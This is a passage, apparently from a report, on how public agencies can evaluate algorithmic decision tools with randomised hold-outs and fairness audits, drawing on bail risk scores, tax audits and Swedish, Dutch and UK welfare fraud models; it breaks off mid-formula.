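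Staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number was even, they gave a printout to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, so the trial measured the effect of informing all three. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked printing. Everyone in the courtroom knew the case number and could notice a missing printout. Nobody the researchers spoke to could think of a way to manipulate the case number.

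Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 people's first hearings from the trial's first year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data and counted how often decisions matched the recommendation. The table combines the two:

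| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| People who later missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| People with a new alleged offence | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

The third row shows why an agency needs a hold-out to interpret its override records. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they could see it and 69.9% of the time when they could not. Showing them the recommendation therefore accounted for only about six percentage points of the agreement.

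Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for riskier men. Such patterns can appear by chance when researchers search many subgroups. The later reanalysis found no significant change in accuracy for either sex.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports the final results, which showed a clearer effect on decisions. Among people with a new-offence score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But missed court dates, new offences, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. New offences followed 28% of cases with the score and 27% of cases without it.

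As tentative explanations, Danser and colleagues suggest that the score may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could have done little to reduce crime.

### Whether the score improved decisions

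Ben-Michael and colleagues ask how often commissioners matched bail to the person's risk, because equal crime rates do not quite show that decisions were equally good. They count cash bail as correct if the person would commit a new offence on a signature bond, and a signature bond as correct otherwise.

The difficulty is selective labels: nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around this when the aim is only to compare the two groups. For new offences, the counts from Imai and colleagues illustrate the method:

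1. Signature bonds followed by a new offence made up 22.38% of hearings without the score and 21.31% with it, so this kind of error fell by 1.07 percentage points.
2. Signature bonds with no new offence rose from 52.39% to 53.06%, or by 0.67 points.
3. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no offence on a signature bond. If 0.67 points more of them received one, 0.67 points fewer must have faced unnecessary cash bail.
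4. Adding the two reductions gives a fall in errors of about 1.7 points.

The 95% range around this simple estimate runs from about nine points better to more than five points worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for details of each case and also found no significant improvement. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the simple calculation suggests the first year's data could not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

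The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had decided each case automatically. This system would have imposed cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the commissioners. The researchers did not know how everyone who faced bail would have behaved if released, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for the automatic system. Even allowing for this uncertainty, it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioners. The journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), reports that commissioners deciding alone were preferable if unnecessary bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data did not show which system was better.

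Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the same facts about each person. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available since.

Their definition of a correct decision considers only what would happen on a signature bond, a weakness they acknowledge. If someone would commit an offence with or without cash bail, imposing it counts as correct even though it prevents nothing. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail makes no difference to 95% of people, so a commissioner who is more accurate by this measure would not necessarily make the county safer.

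### Tax questions and survey experiments

Accuracy is easier to measure when someone knows the right answer in advance. The IRS began a programme of test calls to its telephone help line in 1988, after disputes with GAO over how to survey the line's accuracy. A test caller can ask a tax question with a known answer, so the agency, unlike a court, can score every response.

In 1989 the IRS tried two computer tools for staff who answered the phones. One was a database that replaced their paper reference materials, and the other was an expert system that guided them through the questions to ask each taxpayer. Ho and colleagues report that early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy with the expert system. GAO objected that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the system properly "or at all". The White House budget office then refused to fund the experiment further without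 more testing.

When some staff ignore the tool, an evaluator should offer it to a random group and compare everyone in that group with everyone else. Staff who use the tool should not be compared with colleagues who ignore it, because the two groups may differ in skill or enthusiasm. If accuracy is ten points higher in the group offered the tool and half of that group used it, the tool raised users' accuracy by about 20 points, assuming the offer did nothing for those who ignored it. The IRS needed usage records to make this adjustment.

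In survey experiments, researchers ask officials or judges to decide invented cases and vary the recommendation at random. According to Imai and colleagues, earlier research on how risk scores affect judges relied either on such surveys or on observational data. A survey can include a deliberately wrong recommendation, which would be unethical in a real bail hearing, and it can test hundreds of officials on the same case. But the participants have no backlog, hear no lawyers and send nobody to jail. Field trials show whether people who can spot bad advice in a survey also do so at work.

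In the Dane County trial, one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings, so the results largely describe how one person used the score. Still, they fit the wider evidence. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, but that researchers know little about how responses vary between judges.

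### How a hold-out can mislead

Hanson told the researchers that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing parts of it in cases without a printout. Such guessing makes the groups more alike and hides some of the score's effect. If he had guessed well enough to act on the score in 30% of those hearings, the true rise in agreement would be about eight points, not the six measured. A trial diluted that much would also need twice as many cases.

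Repeat arrests made guessing easier, because Hanson could remember a person's history from an earlier hearing where he had the printout. In trials elsewhere, the same research group randomised by person, which prevents this but still lets officials learn the tool's general logic. To prevent both, an agency has to randomise by official.

After an agency has used a model for years, staff may have forgotten how to work without it, and recent recruits may never have learned. The hold-out would then usefully show what would happen if the agency switched the model off tomorrow. But the model would look better than it would against practised staff, so the agency should not treat the difference in results as evidence that adopting it was wise. Engstrom and Ho count preserving manual expertise among the benefits of a continuing hold-out.

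Cases can also affect one another. If both groups of benefit claims share ten investigators and the model finds more complicated problems, hold-out claims may wait longer or receive hastier checks. Giving each group its own investigators would prevent this. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a printout in one bail case does not influence decisions in later ones, and they use only first arrests to make that assumption more plausible.

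They also assume that the score can affect people's later behaviour only through the bail decision. But Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the score when announcing his decision, and hearing in open court that they were high-risk might have changed how people behaved. There is no evidence that this happened, but the design did not rule it out.

Even a perfect hold-out measures only the difference between results with the model and results without it. In the benefits example, staff found 30 problems per 1,000 claims with the model and 20 without it. If 90 claims per 1,000 had problems, both methods missed most of them. The agency would still need to investigate randomly chosen claims to learn how many had problems.

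### Leaving the procedure to chance

The obvious complaint about a hold-out is that it treats people in the same position differently for no reason connected to their case. In Dane County, an even case number lowered the chance of a signature bond by 13 percentage points for someone with a new-offence score of 5, and it would be hard to convince that person that the procedure was fair.

The usual reply is that nobody knew which procedure was better. Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and said he would be "astonished" if it made no difference to missed court dates, new offences or time in jail. The final results showed no significant difference in any of the three. If the county had trusted his judgement and used the score in every case from the start, everyone with a score of 5 would have faced the stricter treatment, with no measurable gain in safety.

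Even without an experiment, chance affects people's cases because it often determines which official handles them. An agency that introduces a tool one office at a time treats people differently according to where they live, and may learn little from doing so. These comparisons weaken the complaint about randomising but do not fully answer it, because an agency that deliberately randomises people is responsible for what happens to both groups.

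The reply is convincing only while both procedures are lawful and there is real doubt about which is better. An agency should not withhold a check that the law requires, or continue a hold-out after strong evidence that one group is being harmed. It can protect people by fixing the sample size and end date in advance, giving both groups the same right to appeal, and letting an outside panel see early results and stop the experiment.

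## Testing for unequal errors between groups

An agency can have a low overall error rate even if most of its mistakes affect one group of claimants. Auditors check for this by comparing error rates between groups, such as women and men. They can compare several kinds of error rate, and one kind may be higher for women while another is higher for men.

### Four comparisons

Suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 claims in the running caseload come from parents born abroad, and that a large random audit has shown where the 360 missed cases are:

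| | Parents born abroad | Other parents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Flagged claims | 800 | 1,200 |
| Flagged claims with a problem | 240 | 360 |
| Unflagged claims with a problem | 20 | 340 |

Auditors can calculate four rates from these counts:

| Rate | Calculation | Parents born abroad | Other parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged claims ÷ all claims | 20% | 7.5% |
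| Hit rate | Flagged claims with a problem ÷ flagged claims | 30% | 30% |
| False flag rate | Flagged sound claims ÷ all sound claims | 15% | 5.5% |
| Miss rate | Unflagged claims with a problem ÷ all claims with a problem | 8% | 49% |

The hit rates are identical, so an agency that looked only at the results of its investigations would see no difference between the groups. But the model is almost three times as likely to flag a sound claim if the parent was born abroad. It also misses about half of the problems in other parents' claims but very few in claims from parents born abroad.

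An agency can calculate the flag rate from its list of cases and the hit rate from its investigations, but it needs a random sample of unflagged cases to calculate the miss rate. If the auditors knew only that between 0% and 30% of unflagged claims had a problem, the miss rate could be from 0% to 80% for parents born abroad and from 0% to 93% for other parents.

The false flag rate also depends on the unflagged claims, but less so when problems are rare, because most unflagged claims are then sound. With the same information missing, the rate would be between 15% and 20% for parents born abroad and between 5% and 7.5% for the others. These ranges don't overlap, so the auditors could tell which group had the higher false flag rate even without a random sample.

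Which rate matters most depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a stressful check, the false flag rate measures the burden on people who did nothing wrong. If it leads to help, as when a hotline sends a social worker to a child at risk, a high miss rate may do more harm.

An agency usually can't equalise all the rates at once. They are linked by an identity, in which p is the share of a group's claims that have a problem, h is the hit rate and m is the miss rate:

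false flag rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h) / h × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same hit rate and miss rate but different values of p, their false flag rates must differ. In the example, p is 6.5% for parents born abroad and 4.4% for the others. With a hit rate of 30% and a miss rate of 50% in both groups, the false flag rates would be about 8% and 5%. Auditors should therefore choose their main measure before they see the results, because otherwise the agency may pick whichever measure makes it look fair.

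### The outcome test

The outcome test uses hit rates to detect discrimination, an idea usually credited to the economist Gary Becker. If officials investigate one group on weaker suspicion than another, the extra claims they investigate are less likely to contain a problem, so that group's hit rate should fall. On this reasoning, equal hit rates imply equal treatment, and a lower hit rate for one group suggests that officials are too quick to investigate it.

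The reasoning holds for the least suspicious claims that officials investigate, but a hit rate is an average over all the investigated claims. The average can mislead when risk is spread differently within each group. In the following example, the agency's rule is to investigate every claim with at least a 30% chance of a problem:

| Claims investigated | Group A, 30% threshold | Group B, 30% threshold | Group B, threshold lowered to 20% |
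|---|---|---|---|
| With a 20% chance of a problem | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| With a 40% chance | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| With an 80% chance | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Problems found | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |

When officials apply the 30% threshold to both groups, the hit rates are 40% for group A and 60% for group B, and the outcome test wrongly suggests that officials are too hard on group A. If they lower the threshold for group B alone, both hit rates are 40% and the test misses the discrimination. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because most investigated cases are well above the margin at which officials decide.

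A better test compares hit rates only among claims just above the threshold. In the last column of the table, those claims have a hit rate of 20%, compared with 40% in group A, which shows the lower standard. The agency must have logged the scores and have enough claims near the threshold in each group. When officials choose cases without a score, auditors can look for borderline cases by comparing strict and lenient officials, as in the earlier example of the two bail judges.

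### Sweden's parental benefit

The Swedish model for checking parental benefit claims shows how much the choice of measure matters. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the Social Insurance Agency, compared each group's share of the mistakes in a random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. It concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency refused to give journalists the data, but ISF released it.

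Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate the make-up of the whole caseload. Men were 43.94% of the random sample, for example, which implied about 430,000 men among the 977,730 applications. The share of random cases with mistakes then gave an estimate of how many men and women had made none, which is the denominator of the false flag rate. The results below are ratios, so 2 means that the rate for the first group was twice as high:

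| Groups compared | Flag rate | False flag rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The model selected women more often than men, was right about them less often, and flagged a larger share of those who had made no mistake. Since women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, these results together are strong evidence that the model treated women worse.

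The evidence is more mixed for people with a foreign background, meaning those born abroad or with two parents born abroad. Their hit rate was higher, so the outcome test would suggest that the agency was too lenient with them. But those who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as their counterparts with a Swedish background. Lighthouse Reports also found that the group made up a larger share of the people the model selected than of the people with mistakes in the random sample. These findings show an unequal burden, but they do not prove that the model used a lower threshold for this group. A model that picks about one application in 200 will mostly select from the groups with the largest number of very risky claims, even if its scores are accurate.

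The Social Insurance Agency rejected the inspectorate's findings, saying it was unclear whether the tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The agency later designed its own fairness check. A group fails the first step if its share among the selected people is double or half its share in the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. For groups that fail, the agency compares their share of selected people with their share of confirmed mistakes, and allows a difference of up to ten points.

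Lighthouse Reports applied this check to the 2017 data, and the model passed. Only the result for people with higher education failed the first step, and it passed the second. The limits are very loose. The model would still have passed if men's share had fallen from 44% to just above 22%, so it could have selected nearly four times as many women as men. The check also looks at one trait at a time, so it could miss a problem that affects mainly women with a foreign background. Lighthouse Reports couldn't test for this either, because it couldn't combine traits in its data.

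The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. It also said that the model was more accurate than random selection. But being investigated is itself a burden, and a model that is more accurate than random selection can still treat groups unequally.

IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened its inquiry in June 2025. In September, the agency told IMY that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had taken the model out of use so that it could assess whether the model complied with new EU rules on AI. The agency had no plans to bring the model back because it now received absence data from employers. IMY closed the case because the model was no longer in use.

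### Student grants in the Netherlands

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simpler system to decide which students to check, with scoring rules written by people rather than machine learning. Students living away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claim it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored each student by type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff worked through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate with a home visit.

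DUO also checked 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse by 3.6% and 3.8% of them. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report DUO commissioned from a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, used these samples to examine the scoring rules. Some distances from the parents' home were consistently linked with misuse, but the samples gave too little support for using age or type of education as a sign of risk. DUO had therefore given vocational students higher scores for years without good evidence.

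The random samples could not show whether misuse differed by origin. About 22% of grant recipients in 2014 had a non-European migration background, so a sample of 387 would include about 85 of them and perhaps three cases of misuse. The evidence of skewed selection came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which had information on the origins of all recipients and supplied totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed the 2014 recipients through each stage:

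| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Most of the skew arose after the scoring. Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score, but 6.2 times as likely to be on the list staff selected. An audit of the scoring rules alone would have missed this increase. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials. They had instructions to skip student housing and to consider whether a student was registered with relatives or close to the parents' home, so distance from the parents' home counted in both the scoring and the selection.

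The outcome test gives the opposite impression. The figures in the table imply that visits found misuse by about 60% of the selected students with a non-European background and about 17% of the others. A defender of the system could argue that DUO should have visited the first group even more often, although students in that group were also three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse. The low hit rate for everyone else could mean that staff chose those students badly, and it does not measure misuse among the many students DUO did not visit.

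Appeals would not have revealed the problem either. In 2014, 85% of the students who objected to a finding of misuse had a non-European background, but DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before the figures on origin were available. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. After seeing the figures, the education minister wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Ad Valvas, an Amsterdam university news outlet. The government announced a €61 million compensation plan.

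Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the minister had already stopped the risk profiling and told DUO to check students at random. In 2026 a state commission recommended that the government stop data-driven profiling altogether and check people at random or check everyone. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that DUO is nonetheless working on a new selection system, which the current minister has promised to have independently reviewed before DUO introduces it.

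### When the agency doesn't record the trait

Many agencies don't know the ethnicity or religion of the people whose cases they decide. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts collecting such data. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it is unclear how the two laws interact.

This uncertainty can stop agencies from checking for unequal errors. Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, concluded in *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) that the state's work against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals was not effective. The Swedish government replied that agencies were held back partly by doubts about which methods they could use to map the risk. It asked the country's equality ombudsman to support them.

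The Dutch solution was to send the list of cases to a statistics office that returned only totals for each group, so DUO never learned the origin of any individual student. This is probably the best option for countries with suitable population registers. An earlier study by the consultancy PwC used the origins of students in each postcode area and could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated like cases alike.

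Auditors can also search for badly treated groups without any data on protected traits. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this on the same student records in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster that varies most on a chosen measure, here the probability of a high-risk score. It then checks on a separate part of the data whether the differences between clusters are larger than chance would produce.

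The cluster with the highest scores consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents. This matched the groups that the statistics office's data had shown to be disadvantaged. But DUO's rules gave high scores to these same characteristics, so the program's result mostly reflected the rules. Auditors would still have needed outside information to learn that the cluster contained many students with a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, which seems right.

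### Race in US tax audits

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. About 12% of the US population is Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname is three times as common, and living in their neighbourhood is four times as common. Multiplying the starting odds by 2 × 3 × 4 gives a probability of about 77% that the taxpayer is Black. This assumes that the three characteristics are independent among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. The estimates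 were reasonably accurate when the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

They then estimated the difference in audit rates in two ways:

1. The probabilistic estimate splits each person between the groups. Someone with a 77% probability counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer. This gave audit rates of 1.24% and 0.43%, a ratio of 2.9.
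2. The linear estimate fits a straight line to the relationship between the probability and the audit rate, and compares the two ends of the line. This gave a larger gap of 1.34 percentage points and a ratio of 4.7.

The first estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are actually Black face more audits. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true ratio should lie between the two estimates. Better information about race would narrow this range of 2.9 to 4.7, but a larger sample would not, because the range is not an ordinary margin of error.

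Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit more often, and the IRS audits people who claim it more heavily. But in the researchers' main breakdown, this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. Around 70% arose because, among people who claimed the credit, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others. These shares vary with how they are calculated.

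Computers choose most of these audits without using race, so officials were unlikely to be singling people out. To find the cause, the researchers needed to know how much tax people had underreported, including those whom the IRS would not normally audit. The agency's random research audits supplied this. The researchers pooled nearly 72,000 of them from 2010 to 2014 and used those of credit claimants as a miniature population with known answers. They ranked the returns by various rules and selected from the top until they reached the actual audit rate for claimants, about 1.45%:

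| Selection rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed refundable credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed refundable credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

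The government pays out refundable credits even if they exceed the tax a person owes. The simulated rules selected Black claimants more often when they targeted overclaimed credits, but less often when they targeted all underreported tax. The gap was wider with predicted overclaims than with known ones, so weaknesses in the prediction may have added to the effect of targeting overclaimed credits.

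The difference arises because the rules find different kinds of mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't qualify, for example because the child didn't live with the taxpayer long enough. The researchers estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants made this kind of error. The people who owed the most unpaid tax had hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

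The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so the evidence about the model's actual effect is indirect. But according to public documents, the main programme for auditing these claimants aims to find people who are ineligible for refundable credits, and the simulated rule with that aim produced nearly the same gap as the real audits. Together, these facts are convincing evidence that much of the gap comes from a policy choice.

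The choice makes audits cheaper. An audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 otherwise. Pursuing all underreported tax would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit by about $310. But by the researchers' figures, auditing the returns predicted to have the most underreported tax would detect around $4,200 more underreporting per return. The IRS would gain on average, though with a fixed number of examiners it might have to audit fewer people.

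Examiners can miss hidden income even in random audits, and if they miss it more often for one race than another, the comparison will be wrong. The researchers expect this to matter little for people who claim the credit, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among high-income taxpayers.

The IRS later confirmed the study's findings, and its commissioner told Congress that the agency would be "laser-focused" on racial disparities in audits. FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias* reports that GAO found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the rules in the main audit selection program. Some of the program's risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations.

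### Small groups

The tax researchers had millions of returns, but an ordinary audit has a few hundred cases. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 cases from a minority that makes up 5% of the caseload. If reviewers find two errors in those 30, the estimated error rate is 6.7%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%. One error more or less would move the estimate to 10% or 3.3%. The minority's true error rate could therefore be much lower than everyone else's or several times higher.

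Auditors can narrow the interval by oversampling the small group, which means giving its cases a higher chance of selection. Suppose they draw 300 of the minority's 1,000 cases and 300 of the other 19,000. If reviewers again find errors in 6.7% of the minority's cases, the interval narrows to about 4% to 10%. The auditors then weight each case as usual, so that a minority case stands for about three cases and any other case for about 63. Oversampling makes the margin of error for the whole caseload about a third wider.

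To compare miss rates, auditors need to oversample unflagged cases from the minority, and may need thousands of them if problems are rare. In the example at the start of this section, only 20 of the 3,200 unflagged claims from parents born abroad had a problem, so a sample of 300 of these claims would include about two with a problem.

To oversample a group directly, auditors must know who belongs to it before the draw. If the agency doesn't record this information, they can instead oversample neighbourhoods where many members of the group live and ask the selected people about their background later. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so the auditors should report how many declined.

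Many fairness checks compare a single ratio with a fixed limit, regardless of group size. Under the "four-fifths rule", for example, one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that such checks often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real differences between large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify a "no-power zone", where there are too few cases to detect unfairness. An agency shouldn't report a result in that zone as evidence of equal treatment.

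Testing many groups makes auditors more likely to find a difference that isn't real. If they make 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level is about 64%. They can reduce this risk by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as leads for the next audit. A stricter threshold for every comparison also reduces the risk, but makes real differences in small groups even harder to detect.

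### Bias in the reviewers

All these comparisons treat the reference decision as correct. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong in each of two groups, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong decisions in both. If they also mark 2% of the correct decisions as wrong in one group and 6% in the other, they will report error rates of 5.4% and 9.2%. The whole difference would come from the reviewers' mistakes, and a larger random sample would only make it look more certain.

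The Dutch home visits may have had this problem. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased, so the 60% hit rate for students with a non-European background depends on the inspectors' judgement. Erasmus Magazine reports that students won a quarter of the court cases over repayment of their grants.

A procedure can also produce biased findings even when no reviewer is prejudiced. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post, and generally disallows a credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that people on low incomes may struggle to understand the letter, obtain the documents or find expert help. Some of the errors recorded in these audits may therefore be valid claims by people who didn't reply. Auditors should record a missing reply separately from evidence that a claim was wrong.

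Auditors can hide a claimant's name, nationality or address from reviewers when the rules don't depend on these details. They should measure and correct for reviewer error separately in each group. To test for prejudice directly, they can give reviewers copies of the same file with different names assigned at random. If reviewers find more errors under some names than others, the facts of the case cannot explain the difference.

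## A published example: the UK's Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an audit of a machine-learning model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances for signs of fraud. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and an advance is a loan that new claimants can request to cover their costs until the first payment. The audit uses several of the methods described above, including a random sample of unflagged cases, reviewers who don't see the model's score, and comparisons between groups.

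DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness on requests from April 2024 to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The assessment gives many ratios but few counts, so readers have to work out what the ratios mean.

### How the model and the control sample work

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, staff interviewed everyone who asked for an advance. In a data protection assessment, DWP attributes a rise in fraud during the pandemic to the loss of these interviews. The department began using the model in 2021, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

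The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If neither the model nor another fraud control flags the request, the department pays it automatically, usually on the same day. Requests that the model flags as high-risk go to a member of staff, who reviews the available information and approves or refuses payment. Staff also receive a random sample of the requests that the model rated low-risk, which could reveal fraud the model missed.

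Staff see no risk rating and aren't told that the model made the referral. This blind review is a strength of the design, but staff do know that every request in their queue was selected somehow, because the department pays the others automatically. If random low-risk requests make up only a small share of the queue, staff could reasonably treat every referral as suspicious. The assessment doesn't give that share.

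According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record that DWP published in December 2025, the department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. Fraud investigators had judged those older claims, according to the data protection assessment, which lists bias and mistakes in the historical data as a risk. If the department retrains the model mainly on requests that the model referred, the selective labels problem will return. Adding the random low-risk requests to the training data would help, but DWP withheld the description of that data from the transparency record.

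### The headline figure

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent requests than a random control sample. To calculate this, the department compared the share of high-risk requests that staff confirmed as fraudulent with the share they confirmed in the control sample. It describes the sample as a combination of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions".

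If that means half of each, the figure is impossible. Let h be the share of high-risk requests that staff find fraudulent, and l the share of low-risk ones. The rate in a half-and-half sample is (h + l) / 2, so the ratio is:

h ÷ [(h + l) / 2] = 2h / (h + l)

This ratio cannot be more than 2, and it reaches 2 only if staff find no fraud among the low-risk requests. For example, if they find fraud in 30% of high-risk requests and in no low-risk ones, the rate in the whole sample is 15%, so the ratio is 2.

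The department must therefore have done something else. There are at least three possibilities:

- It drew equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, then weighted the results to match the whole caseload.
- It drew the same percentage of each, such as 1% of high-risk requests and 1% of low-risk ones. The sample would then have the same mix as the caseload and need no weights.
- It compared the high-risk requests with only the low-risk part of the sample.

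If q is the share of all requests that the model rates high-risk, the first two methods both give:

ratio = h / [qh + (1 − q)l]

Suppose the model rates 2% of requests high-risk, and staff find fraud in 15% of those and 5% of the rest. The fraud rate across the caseload is then 5.2%, and the high-risk rate is 2.9 times that. Comparing the high-risk rate with the rate in an unweighted sample, half high-risk and half low-risk, would give a ratio of 1.5, and comparing it with the low-risk rate alone would give 3.0. The headline figure is therefore possible, but readers cannot check it without knowing which calculation the department used.

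To make the figure checkable, the department would need to publish:

- the number of requests the model scored, and how many it rated high-risk
- the number of requests drawn at random from each of these groups
- the number in each group that staff found fraudulent
- the weights, if it used any, and a margin of error for the ratio.

The margin of error could be large. If the low-risk sample in the example contained 500 requests and staff found fraud in 25, the true rate among low-risk requests could be from about 3.3% to 7.3%. The ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as 4, even if the department knew the rate for high-risk requests exactly.

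Another reason to ask for the counts is that a properly weighted control sample would provide a direct estimate of how many advance requests are fraudulent. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure this and inferred the level from wider fraud statistics. Perhaps the control sample is too small for a direct estimate, or the checks on each request are not thorough enough.

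### Who the model refers

The assessment compares each group of claimants with the largest group of the same kind. The referral ratio below is a group's chance of referral divided by the comparison group's. The correct-referral ratio is the group's hit rate divided by the comparison group's, counting a referral as correct if staff refused payment. The assessment does not give the hit rates themselves, so the last two columns assume a 30% hit rate for each comparison group, as in the running caseload.

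| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Implied hit rate | Wrong-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 37% | 1.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 26% | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 17% | 3.3 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 7% | 65 |
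| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 29% | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 17% | 0.4 |

Suppose the model refers 100 of 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44. At a hit rate of 30%, staff refuse 30 of those and approve 70. Among 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, the model refers 280. Their hit rate is 0.58 × 30%, or 17.4%, so staff refuse about 49 and approve about 231. The older group therefore has 3.3 times as many wrong referrals.

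This result does not depend much on the assumed 30%. In general:

wrong-referral ratio = r × (1 − ch) / (1 − h)

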